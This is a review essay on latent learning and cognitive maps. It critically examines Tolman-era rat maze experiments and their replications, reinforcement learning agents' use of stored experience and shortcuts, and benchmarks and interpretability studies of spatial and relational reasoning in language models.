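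These results show that the original experience held enough information to answer the question, and that the model could use it once it was back in the context. But they do not show that the model's parameters held the information in a usable form, or that a model could find the right episode by itself. The experimenters, who knew the question, picked the episode for the model. Lampinen and colleagues say they deliberately did not address how a model would find it.

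The supplied episode was especially helpful in the imitation version of the maze, because it had to come from the same maze, include the goal object and start at or near the agent's current position. An agent could therefore succeed without any map of the maze by retracing the old route until the object came into view. Seward's rats had no such record to follow when they chose the side where they had just been fed.

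Lampinen and colleagues compare retrieval to episodic memory, which is memory for particular events and depends on the hippocampus. D. P. Kimble and E. G. Greene reported in 1968 that rats with hippocampal damage showed no latent learning. But Kimble and two other colleagues found latent learning in such rats in 1982, so the animal evidence for the comparison is mixed.

Developers can also get round the problem by adding reversed versions of facts to the training data, but they have to guess which questions will matter. Alternatively, a model can reason in writing before it answers. The codebook model could in principle recite the definition and then encode from it, which would serve the same purpose as the oracle. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) cites a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that such reasoning is critical for using stored knowledge, even when the model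 has stored it perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues' near-zero scores are for models that answer straight away, and a model that reasons first might do much better.

### Training on answers that nobody has checked

Xiong and colleagues, at Fudan University, Baidu and elsewhere, used existing Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. In their ordinary rewarded training, the model writes several answers to each question (four in mathematics), and each correct answer earns a reward. The method, called group relative policy optimisation, then compares the answers with one another:

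Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the unrewarded stage, nobody checks the answers and every advantage is fixed at 1, so training pushes the model towards whatever it has just written, right or wrong. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model. It is debatable whether this stage is really unrewarded, because an advantage of 1 treats every answer as a success. If all the answers in a group earned the same reward, rᵢ minus the mean would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

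The table gives each model's average score, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Original | After unrewarded stage | Rewarded training only | Unrewarded, then rewarded | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 3.1 |
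| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 0.8 |

The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 23.0 to 64.4 without any reward. Rewarded training raised it to 88.5, whether or not the unrewarded stage came first.

The researchers also trained models to operate phone and computer screens. After the unrewarded stage, a 3-billion-parameter model chose the right type of action 67.3% of the time on one benchmark, up from 38.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2 percentage points there and got slightly worse on several other measures. Xiong and colleagues suggest that smaller models are easier to change because their initial behaviour is less stable.

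### Is this latent learning?

The models improved before they received any reward, whereas Blodgett's rats improved only after eating in the maze. Some early improvement doesn't rule out latent learning, since Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats also improved a little. The rats revealed their hidden learning by how fast they improved once there was food. Xiong and colleagues compare the best scores the models reached, so their comparison doesn't show whether the unrewarded stage made the models learn faster once rewards began.

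Some of the early gain may come from more consistent answers and formatting rather than new knowledge. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.0 on GSM8K, below both the 1-billion-parameter Llama (26.8) and the 3-billion-parameter one (45.6). A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic. More likely, it solved many of the problems but gave its answers inconsistently or in a form the scoring program did not accept. Training on its own answers could make it settle on its most common answer and format.

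The Qwen results fit this explanation. The Qwen training prompts required the final answer in a marked box, while the Llama prompts did not. On GSM8K, the unrewarded stage changed the three Qwen scores by only −0.5, +0.8 and −0.6 points.

The training formula may also favour short answers, because it divides each answer's contribution by its length. Write |o| for the length of an answer o, π(o) for its probability and ∇ for the direction in which training changes the parameters. For answers that the current model has just written, with every advantage at 1, the average push is

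average of (1/|o|)·∇log π(o) = ∇(average of 1/|o|).

So the first update makes short answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. If the original model lost marks because its answers were too long, this would raise its score without teaching it any mathematics. Comparing answer lengths before and after the stage would test this.

Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that the unrewarded stage improves expected performance, or at least does not reduce it. They assume that the better a next word is, the more probability the model writing the answers gives it relative to a fixed reference model. This assumes much of what needs explaining. If the two models start out identical, as is usual, the formula in the proof returns the same model, with no improvement.

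The final advantage of 0.4 to 3.1 points is also uncertain. For mathematics, Xiong and colleagues list 500 steps for both kinds of training, but they do not say whether the two-stage and comparison models had the same total. If the two-stage models had 500 steps of each kind and the comparison models had only 500 rewarded steps, the two-stage models had twice as much training.

They also report the best average score on the test benchmarks. Choosing a version of the model by its test score counts lucky results as progress, and a longer run may offer more versions to choose from. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions, so one question changes the score on them by 3.3 or 2.5 points. About four-fifths of the 3.1-point advantage for Qwen 1.5B comes from five questions. For Llama 3B, the unrewarded stage led to lower final scores on three of the four larger benchmarks, but four questions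 on the two small ones more than offset those losses.

All six models finished slightly ahead. If each had an even chance of doing so, this would happen only about once in 64 times, but extra training could produce the same pattern. The best-supported result is that models can score higher after training on their own unchecked answers.

### Why the two studies disagree

Xiong and colleagues count it as latent learning if a model improves without reward and then improves further with it. Lampinen and colleagues require the model to learn information while training on one task, t, and then use it for another task, t′, on which it was not trained. Xiong's models faced the same kind of task in both stages, with only the reward changing, so they were never tested on a t′.

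By Xiong's standard, Lampinen's models would do well at the first step, because in the language tests they learned thousands of facts and codebooks by predicting text, without any rewards. A model could therefore get better at mathematics by practising without rewards and still be unable to say who taught Aristotle. Xiong's results do not contradict Lampinen's, but Lampinen's test is closer to the rat experiments because it measures whether knowledge that was no use during training becomes useful later.

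The evidence on both sides comes from fairly small models. Lampinen's language models mostly had 12 layers and were trained on artificial data, and none of Xiong's had more than 8 billion parameters.

### MERLIN's T-maze

In 2018, Wayne, Hung and colleagues at DeepMind tested an artificial agent, MERLIN, for latent learning in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*. They put it in a simulated T-maze with a different object at the end of each arm. In the first phase, MERLIN collected four apples for a reward of 1 each and could see the objects but not take them. It next collected more apples in a long corridor, then returned to the maze, where a glass case displayed one of the two objects. Doors now hid the objects in the arms, and the agent could open only one. It received 10 points for finding the object on display and lost 3 for taking the other.

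MERLIN learned to choose correctly, while agents that learned what to remember purely from reward chose at random. One of those agents also had a large external memory, so memory alone was not enough. MERLIN learned what to store mainly by predicting what it would see and how much reward would follow. When it saw the object in the case, it retrieved its memory of approaching that object in the first phase. The researchers could tell almost perfectly which arm held the object from what MERLIN retrieved.

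Unlike a rat in its first maze, MERLIN trained on this three-part task over many episodes with new pairs of objects. The objects had no value when it first saw them in an episode, but it could learn across episodes that remembering them led to reward. Its memory was wiped between episodes, so MERLIN shows that an agent can use something it noticed earlier in the same episode, whereas Lampinen's agents had to use what they had seen in earlier ones. Like MERLIN, Lampinen's reinforcement learning agents learned to reconstruct what they saw, but this was not enough for them to use earlier episodes in this way.

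### Scoring the first moment of reward

A more recent test, in *Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026), used agents built from networks of linked oscillators, which store information in the relative timing of their rhythms. The agents explored a small grid for 80 episodes without an external reward. A goal then appeared, and Trappe measured how often they succeeded before any rewarded trial, when they could not yet have learned from the new reward.

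Agents that had replayed imagined journeys between episodes succeeded 39.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% for agents that had explored but not replayed. When Trappe scrambled the timing that carried the stored information, success fell to 3.9%. This is good evidence that the benefit came from the stored information, because scrambling would not have removed a benefit that came from extra computation alone. Dyna-Q, which replays exact records of its steps, succeeded 65.8% of the time.

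Scoring the first moment avoids a weakness in Xiong's comparison, because later rewarded training cannot affect the result. But the exploration was not entirely free of reward, since the agents received an internal curiosity signal and a small penalty for each step. All eight conditions that Trappe lists appear to include exploration, so none is an unexposed control. The comparison with 6.5% therefore measures what replay adds to exploration, but it does not show how often an agent new to the grid would have reached the goal.

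## Detours and shortcuts in mazes

In detour and shortcut tests, the experimenter keeps the food in the same place and either closes a path that the subject knows or opens one that it has never used. In most latent learning tests, the experimenter instead puts a reward in a familiar place and does not change the routes to it.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, used a new route to define what it means for a rat to expect food at a place L. In their definition, a hungry rat trained on path P expects food at L if it takes the path that points straight at L when the experimenter blocks P and offers several others. The rat has never run along that path, so no reward can have strengthened the habit of taking it. They rejected an earlier definition, which required only that the rat run down P when put there, because a theorist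 who thinks that rats learn only responses to stimuli would predict the same run. The two theories would then differ only in their vocabulary.

A rat can still choose correctly for several reasons. It may have a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places relate that it can use for routes it has never taken. It may have stored only a heading, the direction of the food from one familiar spot. It may be approaching a landmark beside the food. Or it may be repeating the turns of a cached route that happen to fit one of the new paths.

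### The blocked path

In 1930, Tolman and Honzik tested rats in a maze with three paths of different lengths from the start to the food. The second-shortest path joined the shortest one partway along, and the two shared a stretch from there. When the experimenters blocked the shortest path before this junction, rats that knew all three paths took the second-shortest. When they blocked the shared stretch instead, the rats went directly to the longest path, the only one that still led to the food.

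A rat that simply ranked the paths by preference would have tried the middle path next. A model-free learner or a basic successor learner would have done the same, because neither uses an encounter with the block to re-evaluate a path it was not on. A learner that plans ahead, or replays remembered steps before it chooses again, could go straight to the longest path.

However, the rat does not need to know any distances or angles. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* demonstrates a model in a simulated copy of this maze that learns a topological representation, a record of which places connect to which. The rat also has little to work out if it can see the block from the start.

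Animals in later experiments have not always adjusted so neatly. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, experimenters blocked the usual route of 14 mice with an opaque barrier. The mice took 10.4 days on average to settle on one detour, defined as taking it in more than 75% of trials on two consecutive days. Only three settled on the second-shortest route, while the other 11 chose a route around the edge with fewer junctions. The detour they finally settled on was already the most common one on the first day, so the delay doesn't show that they were lost. The 11 may also have known the shorter route but preferred one with fewer decisions.

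### The sunburst maze

Tolman and colleagues tested shortcuts with 56 female rats. A starting path led onto a round table 90 cm across, and a walled alley led off the far side. The route turned left, right and right again after the alley, then ran 1.5 metres to a food box. The only light in the room came from a desk lamp with a 5-watt bulb, which stood 15 cm behind the box and shone down this last stretch. Each rat made five full runs over two days.

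For the test, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the food box and the rest of the route, and attached 18 new paths to the table at intervals of 10 degrees, a pattern that gave the maze its later name. Twelve of the paths were 1.8 m long, and one of these, path 6, ended 10 cm from where the entrance to the food box had been. The six on the far left were only 60 cm long because the room was too small for longer ones. Each rat had one trial, with no food, and chose a path by running to the end of it.

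Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) took path 6. If the rats had chosen at random among the 12 long paths, only four or five would have taken it. Another nine took path 1, the furthest to the right. Only 9% took path 9 or 10, the two closest to the old alley, although a habit of running up the alley should have sent the rats there. Tolman and colleagues concluded that some of the rats had learned where the food was, and that the rest would have with a few more days of training. Two years later, Tolman introduced "cognitive map" and used this experiment as evidence.

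The experimenters did not score the rats' first movements. The rats explored for about three and a half minutes on average, and all of them looked down more than one path before choosing. Eight rats ran to the end of one of the short paths, but the experimenters counted the next path they chose instead. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, object that the short paths led away from the food, so ignoring them biased the remaining choices towards the food. This can't explain the whole result. Four of the eight rats went on to choose path 1, so at most four can have chosen path 6, the shortcut. Excluding all eight, at least 15 of the remaining 45 rats still took the shortcut.

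### The light near the food

A simpler explanation is that the rats were heading for the lamp. They had run towards it for food during training, and path 6 led almost straight to it in the test. A rat could therefore have taken the shortcut without knowing its own location or where the food had been.

Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the rats had faced the light head-on in training but would have met it at an angle of 50 degrees on path 6. If the rats had treated the two views as similar enough to choose path 6, they should also have favoured the neighbouring paths, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, but only five rats chose either. The experimenters thought that the rats had instead used the lamp as a landmark to judge where the food was.

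The angles are less persuasive than they sound because they appear to be measured from the direction in which the lamp was shining. A rat on the table could still have seen the lamp almost directly ahead when it looked down path 6. The small number of rats on the neighbouring paths is also a problem for Tolman's own explanation. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) describes Gentry, Brown and Kaplan's objection that paths 5 and 7 also led close to the food. Rats using a map should therefore have clustered around path 6. For nearly all of them to choose path 6 itself, they would have needed a remarkable ability to distinguish identical paths only 10 degrees apart.

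Experimenters can test the explanations against each other by moving or removing the light. When Gentry and colleagues moved it to the other side in 1947, their rats still mostly chose paths near the old alley. In 2018, Wilson and Wilson built a virtual copy of the maze and tested 20 people in each condition. With the lamp at the goal, four people took path 6. With even lighting and no lamp, one did, and seven took the two paths nearest the alley. Kim regards this as evidence that people followed the light or a learned response, but a difference of three people on path 6 is too small to settle the matter.

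### Replications of the shortcut

More seriously, later experiments have rarely reproduced the shortcut itself. Gentry and colleagues used an almost exact copy of the maze, with all 18 paths at full length, and found that 37.5% of rats took path 9 or 10 and none took path 6. Nine extra training runs did not help, although Tolman had predicted they would. In 1958, Birch and Korn kept the short paths, and none of the seven rats that made a choice took path 5, 6 or 7.

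Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. They classified each experiment by the type of path subjects chose most often, if this was more often than expected by chance.

| Preferred path | Share of the 47 experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the training path | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| Shortcut | 17% |
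| Another path with no special feature | 13% |
| Towards or away from a cue such as a light | 6% |
| Outermost path | 6% |

The first later experiment to find a significant preference for the shortcut, run by Young and colleagues in 1967, used four blind rats. The rats could not have followed a light, but they may have had a habit of turning right. The original route had one left turn and two right turns, and the food lay to the right. The researchers also found that rats in their enclosed maze preferred paths on the right after similar training. When the training route had equal numbers of left and right turns, the preference disappeared.

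Subjects may choose a path next to the old one because it lets them repeat most of what they have learned. In a further experiment, Gentry and colleagues trained 80 rats for 11 days on a longer maze, until the rats averaged 0.35 errors per run. After the experimenters blocked the route, 52.5% of the rats took one of the two paths beside it, although these led away from the food. Only 5% took the shortcut. These rats knew their route, so too little training is a poor explanation for why so few took the shortcut.

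Olton suggested that a rat that knows its way may have a more intelligent reason for choosing a nearby path: it is trying to get round the block and rejoin the old route. Duvelle and Grieves tested this by comparing the two paths beside the old one. If Olton were right, subjects should have preferred the path more likely to cross the old route, but they did not. In one study, untrained rats also favoured the paths beside the old one, so the shape of the maze may attract rats to them before they have learned anything.

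Nobody has explained why Tolman's rats performed so differently from those in later studies. They came from unusual strains bred for good or bad maze performance, and had just spent 18 days in another maze. The experimenters turned the table between rats but left the paths in place, so scent trails could have built up. A year later, in the same laboratory, Ritchie found that rats in another maze steered by the position of their home cages. The 1946 paper does not mention where the cages were. Duvelle and Grieves think none of these factors is enough to explain the difference, since later studies shared many of them and still found no shortcut.

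### Bennett's three alternatives

Problems with shortcut experiments extend well beyond this maze. *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* (Bennett, 1996) reviewed claims about insects, birds, rodents, primates and people. Bennett used "cognitive map" as Tolman, and later O'Keefe and Nadel, had used it, to mean a powerful memory of landmarks that makes new shortcuts possible. Gallistel had used the term for any representation of space. By that definition every animal has a cognitive map, so no shortcut test is needed to find out whether an animal has one.

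Bennett argued that experimenters must rule out three simpler explanations before they credit an animal with a map of Tolman's kind:

1. The route is not really new. A wild animal may have used it before anyone was watching.
2. The animal is using path integration. It keeps a running total of the distances and directions it has travelled, which lets it head straight back to its starting point without remembering any landmarks.
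3. The animal recognises a familiar landmark from a new angle and walks towards it. Once it gets there, it finds the goal in its usual way.

In 1986, Gould reported that honeybees trained to feed at two sites could fly directly from one to the other. Other groups either failed to repeat this or succeeded only when the bees could see prominent landmarks on the far side. Emil Menzel carried chimpanzees around a familiar enclosure while an experimenter hid food. The chimpanzees later took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the path, but they could have done so by walking from one familiar landmark to another.

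Bennett found no study that had ruled out even the second and third explanations together, and concluded that researchers should stop using the term. The finding is stronger than the recommendation, because Bennett could not find a human experiment that met the standard either, yet people can draw maps of places they know. The lack of a conclusive shortcut experiment is therefore weak evidence that an animal has no map.

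Later work has met at least one of the conditions. *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps* (Miller, 2021) discusses a study in which Harten and colleagues tracked fruit bats from their first flight. The bats took new shortcuts within their home ranges and from outside them. Because the researchers had recorded every flight, they could be confident the routes were new. Kim notes that the bats might still have used a landmark that nobody had identified.

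The table shows what each strategy would predict in the two rat mazes.

| What the rat uses | Blocked path (shared stretch closed) | Sunburst, lamp behind the food | Sunburst, lamp moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | longest path | path 6 | path 6, unless the rat takes its bearings from the lamp |
| Heading | depends on the layout | path 6 | path 6, unless the rat takes its bearings from the lamp |
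| Landmark following | no clear prediction | path 6 or a neighbour | a path towards the lamp |
| Cached route | middle path | path 9 or 10 | path 9 or 10 |

In its original form, the sunburst maze can distinguish a rat that follows a cached route from one that approaches the lamp, follows a heading or uses a map, provided that a turning habit does not also favour the right-hand side. Moving the lamp can reveal a rat that approaches it. To distinguish a map from a heading, the experimenter would also have to start the rat from a different place, where the old heading points the wrong way.

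### Rats, people and agents in one changing maze

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) recorded whole journeys in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, because a single choice reveals little about how the subject made it. Their Tartarus maze was a square floor of 10 by 10 removable sections, with a hidden goal that never moved and a black wall to show direction. Removing sections left gaps that forced a detour, and putting them back could open a shortcut. Nine rats ran in a real maze, and 18 people wearing headsets walked through a virtual copy.

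The people and rats first learned to reach the goal with the whole floor in place. They then faced the same sequence of 25 layouts, with ten 45-second trials on each. Simulated model-free, model-based and successor agents also faced this sequence. People reached the goal more often than rats and took more direct routes, but the two species spent their time in similar parts of the maze (a correlation of 0.67).

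The researchers compared the subjects with the agents in three ways. They began by making each agent follow a subject's actual path while it updated its own values. At every step, they converted those values into probabilities for the available moves, using a rule called softmax. In its simplest form, this is

P(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b),

summed over all the moves b available in state s. If an agent values a step left at 1 and a step right at 0, it gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A rat that steps left is then better evidence for that agent than a rat that steps right. Over whole trials, the successor agent gave the best account of 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The model-free agent fitted worst overall.

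Next, de Cothi and colleagues let the agents move for themselves. They first trained each agent on one subject's earlier journeys, then simulated it 100 times on the next layout. The successor agents matched people best in which layouts they found hard. The successor and model-based agents matched the rats about equally well.

Finally, they compared the shapes of the journeys, including their directness and general direction, and measured how close the simulated paths ran to the real ones. The successor agents again came closest to both species overall. On the first five trials of a new layout, however, people's paths were closer to those of the model-based agents. These early trials are nearest to a true detour test, because by the tenth trial a successor agent has had time to correct its table.

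The model-based agents reached the goal more often than the rats did, and more often than the people did in the first five trials. The successor agents' mistakes were more like those of rats and people. After the maze changed, they at first made much the same mistakes as the model-free agents, but within a few trials they learned to avoid the dead ends. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that planning every journey is demanding, so people and rats may fall back on stored predictions once these work well enough. That would also explain why people behaved more like the model-based agents at first.

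But the successor representation matched the rats' behaviour best only among the agents compared. The model-based agent had no stored values to use when its map was out of date, and none of the agents replayed past journeys, because the researchers wanted values that did not vary by chance. A model-based agent with some stored values, or a successor representation agent with replay, might have fitted better. The rats also spent more time near the edges, perhaps because open ground felt dangerous, and none of the agents was designed to avoid it.

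The maze is a good test of whether an agent relies on a cached route, since a model-free agent kept returning to the same area when a gap lay across its path. Some layouts also required subjects to move away from the goal, which would trap a subject that only followed a heading. But the experiment did not include an agent that heads for the goal and feels its way around obstacles. The black wall was also always present, so the experiment cannot show how much the subjects depended on it as a landmark.

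### Training agents to use a shortcut

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) examines, in part, how much exposure an agent needs before it will use a shortcut. Liu and Borisyuk trained small neural networks to reach a target in the corner of a square arena. A long wall separated most of the arena from the corridor that led to the target. In some training episodes the wall had an opening, and in the others a purple panel closed it. The agent saw the colour and distance of whatever lay along 12 lines of sight.

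Each agent trained with a fixed probability p that the opening would be available. To test it, the researchers froze copies of its network at 36 points in training and ran each copy from the same 50 starting positions, once with the opening available and once without. Freezing the network prevents it from learning during the test, much as withholding food does with rats, but the network still has short-term memory within each episode.

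All the agents quickly learned the long way round. Agents trained with the shortcut open in 10% of episodes used it in about half of the test episodes where it was available. Agents trained with it open in at least 30% of episodes used it nearly every time.

The agents had already travelled through the opening and been rewarded for reaching the target, so this is not evidence of a map in Tolman's sense. An agent could succeed by learning one response to a purple panel and another to a gap. To test for a map, the researchers would have to keep the panel closed throughout training and first open it in front of an agent whose weights are frozen. Even then, the agent might go through only because it could see the target on the other side.

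In the Dual Solutions Paradigm, a human test, people learn a fixed route through a maze and can later take shortcuts. Liu and Borisyuk also proposed adding a few demonstrations of shortcuts at the start, which they predicted would make habitual route-followers take shortcuts much more often. If they are right, some people who keep to the old route may know enough to leave it but not realise that they can.

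## Map and route tests for language models

An experimenter can give a language model a maze test by describing the rooms and doors in writing and asking which way to go. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues rewrote a set of human experiments in this way in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023). The original experiments used pictures or videos, so the written versions were unlikely to be in the models' training data. CogEval is a general procedure in which experimenters test one ability with several tasks, vary the tasks' structure and subject, repeat the questions, and use statistics to find out which of these factors affect the score.

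### Tolman's tests in writing

The simplest environment closely resembles the small maze with boxes A and B. A lobby opens onto rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds $50. Room 2 is therefore the better choice. In the reward revaluation test, the prompt describes starting in room 3 and then finding $100 in room 5. In the transition revaluation test, room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5. Either change makes room 1 the better choice. Other prompts block a door or open a new one.

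Momennejad and colleagues used six graphs (sets of places and the links between them). Three were simple lines or trees, and three had dense clusters of places with few links between clusters. Some prompts used people or objects instead of rooms. The researchers asked the OpenAI models each question 30 times at each of three temperatures, and the other models once at each temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the answers are. GPT-4 did best overall.

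| Task | GPT-4's average score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Goal one step away | 0.99 |
| Goal two steps away | 0.82 |
| Goal three steps away | 0.55 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 |
| Detour | 0.55 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 |

The scores behind these averages varied widely between graphs. The graph accounted for more of the variation than the model did, and temperature made no statistically significant difference. The middling scores are also hard to interpret, since guessing between rooms 1 and 2 is right half the time.

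The failures on clustered graphs are more informative. Models could list which rooms were connected, but when they had to find a route, they invented links, took needlessly long paths or went in loops. In 30 attempts at the lowest temperature, GPT-4 never found the shortest path to a room in the next cluster. At other temperatures, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. Momennejad and colleagues suspect that models did better on small graphs because the prompt spelled out every route, so a model had to change only one step. For the clustered graphs, the prompt gave only single links.

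The list of connections works as a component check, showing that the models had the facts but failed to combine them. But some may have failed only because they answered without working through the steps. A prompt to reason step by step raised GPT-4's score on ordinary shortcuts from 0.56 to 1.00, and GPT-3.5's from 0.52 to 1.00. Both perfect scores have no spread, so they may rest on very few problems. Explaining a standard search method to GPT-4 also helped with some of the clustered graphs, though not consistently.

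### A walk through a building

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) presents SPACE, a benchmark that shows a model a walkthrough of one of ten simulated environments instead of giving it a description. The model must then judge the direction of one landmark from another, estimate distances, pick the right sketch map out of four, retrace the route, or find a shortcut after a walkthrough that took detours. One version uses first-person images, and another shows the 2.5-metre square around the current position as a grid of text characters.

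For the last two tasks, the model moves step by step. It scores 0 if it fails to reach the goal. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of its own, so a route twice as long as necessary scores 50%. The table gives scores in percent, with the best model on each task.

| Task | People, images | Best model, images | People, text | Best model, text | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
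| Direction | 82.8 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 30.7 | 25 |
| Distance | 83.2 | 36.5 | 76.5 | 40.2 | 25 |
| Sketch map | 96.6 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 51.7 | 25 |
| Retracing a route | no score | 7.4 | no score | 27.5 | 0 |
| Finding a shortcut | no score | 6.4 | no score | 26.6 | 0 |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded that these models fell short of the spatial intelligence of animals. People scored far higher than the models on the first three tasks, and a separate check suggested that the models could read the images and text well enough. But no animal took these tests, and the researchers give no human scores for the two tasks closest to the rat experiments.

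The shortcut scores are also weak evidence about cognitive maps, because the models lacked a skill that the shortcut test requires. A model could reach the goal and earn part of the score by repeating the walkthrough, detours included. The models usually failed to do this, and their retracing scores were nearly as low as their shortcut scores.

### Scores since 2025

CogEval and SPACE tested models that developers have long since replaced. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, which SPACE had also tested, and the newer GPT-5 the same three maps, written in text characters with every obstacle visible. GPT-4o found a valid route in 80% of attempts on the easiest map and in none on the other two. GPT-5 succeeded every time on all three. Each difficulty level appears to be a single map that the models attempted 100 times, so these scores measure consistency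 on three problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the easy map (66%) than on the middle one (93%), which suggests that scores depend a good deal on the particular map.

How a maze is written down can affect whether a language model solves it. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented five-by-five mazes both as lists of connected squares and as grids of characters. When instructed to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the mazes written as lists but only 34% of those written as grids. Without that instruction, it solved 8% of the mazes written as lists.

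Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a robust internal model of space. But a model that plans well from a list can evidently plan, and it may fail with the grid because it misreads which squares are adjacent. GPT-5-mini, however, did about equally badly with both formats (30% and 32%). The scoring may also have been too strict, because it required an exact match with one stored route even though some mazes had several ways through.

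Models do much worse when they have to work out a layout from what they see. In *Planning with the Views* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues gave 13 models control of a camera in scanned indoor scenes. Each model received a photograph taken somewhere in the scene and a view from above, and had to find where the photograph was taken, to within half a metre and 30 degrees. It could move the camera for up to ten turns.

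The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 21.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Pro 19.9%. More than 90% of successes came after the target was in view, so the models were mostly wandering until they saw it. The best models scored about 50% when they only had to choose, from four options, the view that matched a given series of movements or the movements that matched two given views.

Models also had trouble with spatial tasks in other recent tests that used images or video. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% across a range of spatial tasks, compared with 87.8% for people. *Spatial4D-Bench* (2026) describes GPT-5 inventing a layout to justify a wrong turn while planning a route from first-person video. *KilometerVision* (2026) reports that no model tried path integration on long filmed routes.

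By 2026, the best models could reliably plan a route on a small, complete map described in text, which models from 2023 and 2024 often could not do. They were still far behind people at building a map from images. The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later ones may do better.

### How a model stores a small map

A correct answer does not show how a model arrived at it. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, examined the internal states of 11 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and then asked about a relationship that followed from them. The prompts covered 14 settings in four groups: family trees, orderings such as age, networks in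 which things promote or suppress one another, and equivalence relations.

In most settings, models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. A model may have associations with "Alice" and "Carol" from its training, but it can't have learned there that one meaningless string is the grandmother of another. This control kept the words "mother" and "daughter", so the models could still use what they knew about families in general.

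A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one by a list of numbers, or vector, which it revises from layer to layer. Qin and colleagues recorded these vectors for two prompts, then replaced some of the vectors from one prompt with vectors from the other. They call this a mosaic experiment. In the main example, the two prompts were

- "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol"
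- "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona"

The researchers replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" in the first prompt with the vectors for the first "Eve" from the second prompt. Then they asked the model who Eve's mother was.

The answer depends on what the vectors for "Eve" contain. If the model tags each person with facts, the vectors contain "has mother Daisy" and the answer should be Daisy. The model might instead store a role in the family, such as the person in the middle, and attach a name to that role. Beth and Eve have the same role in their families, so the splice would change only the name, and the answer should be Alice. The models answered as if Eve's mother were Alice.

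They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and as Alice's granddaughter. This is more surprising, because the splice replaced only the first "Beth". As text, the result would be "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol", which does not connect Eve with Carol. The models must therefore have stored, separately from the names, that the daughter in the first statement and the mother in the second were the same person, so Eve took Beth's place in both relationships.

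A further experiment suggested that names and roles simply add together. If n is a name and s a role, the vector is approximately

a(n,s) ≈ (part for the name n) + (part for the role s).

The researchers took the vectors for one name in two different roles and subtracted one from the other, which cancelled out the name and left the difference between the roles. When they added this difference to one person's vector in a new family and subtracted it from another's, the models generally answered as if those two people had swapped roles.

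### Links or coordinates

Qin and colleagues next asked when a model works out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. It could store the two mother–daughter links and combine them when asked, much as a model-based learner combines single steps when it has to choose. Or it could assign each person coordinates as it reads, so that Carol's position already reflects her relationship to Alice. Path integration in animals works in a similar way.

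To decide between these, they used a second prompt, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which differed only in the first relationship and would make Carol Alice's sister. They replaced the original prompt's vectors for "has daughter Carol" with the vectors for the same words in the second prompt. The model should then treat Carol as Alice's sister if Carol's vectors held her position relative to Alice, but still as her granddaughter if they held only the link to Beth.

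The models generally answered that Carol was a granddaughter, which means they had stored the links in pairs and combined them when asked. However, some answers, mostly in the family trees, shifted towards the second prompt, and a few matched it closely. Models therefore sometimes combine some of the links while reading, and the researchers do not know why this happens for some questions and not others.

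Changing one part of a model's memory could also make the model contradict itself. After the part that links Alice's role to her name was changed to hold "Daisy", the model named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter. The two answers depend on separate stored associations, not on a single consistent family tree.

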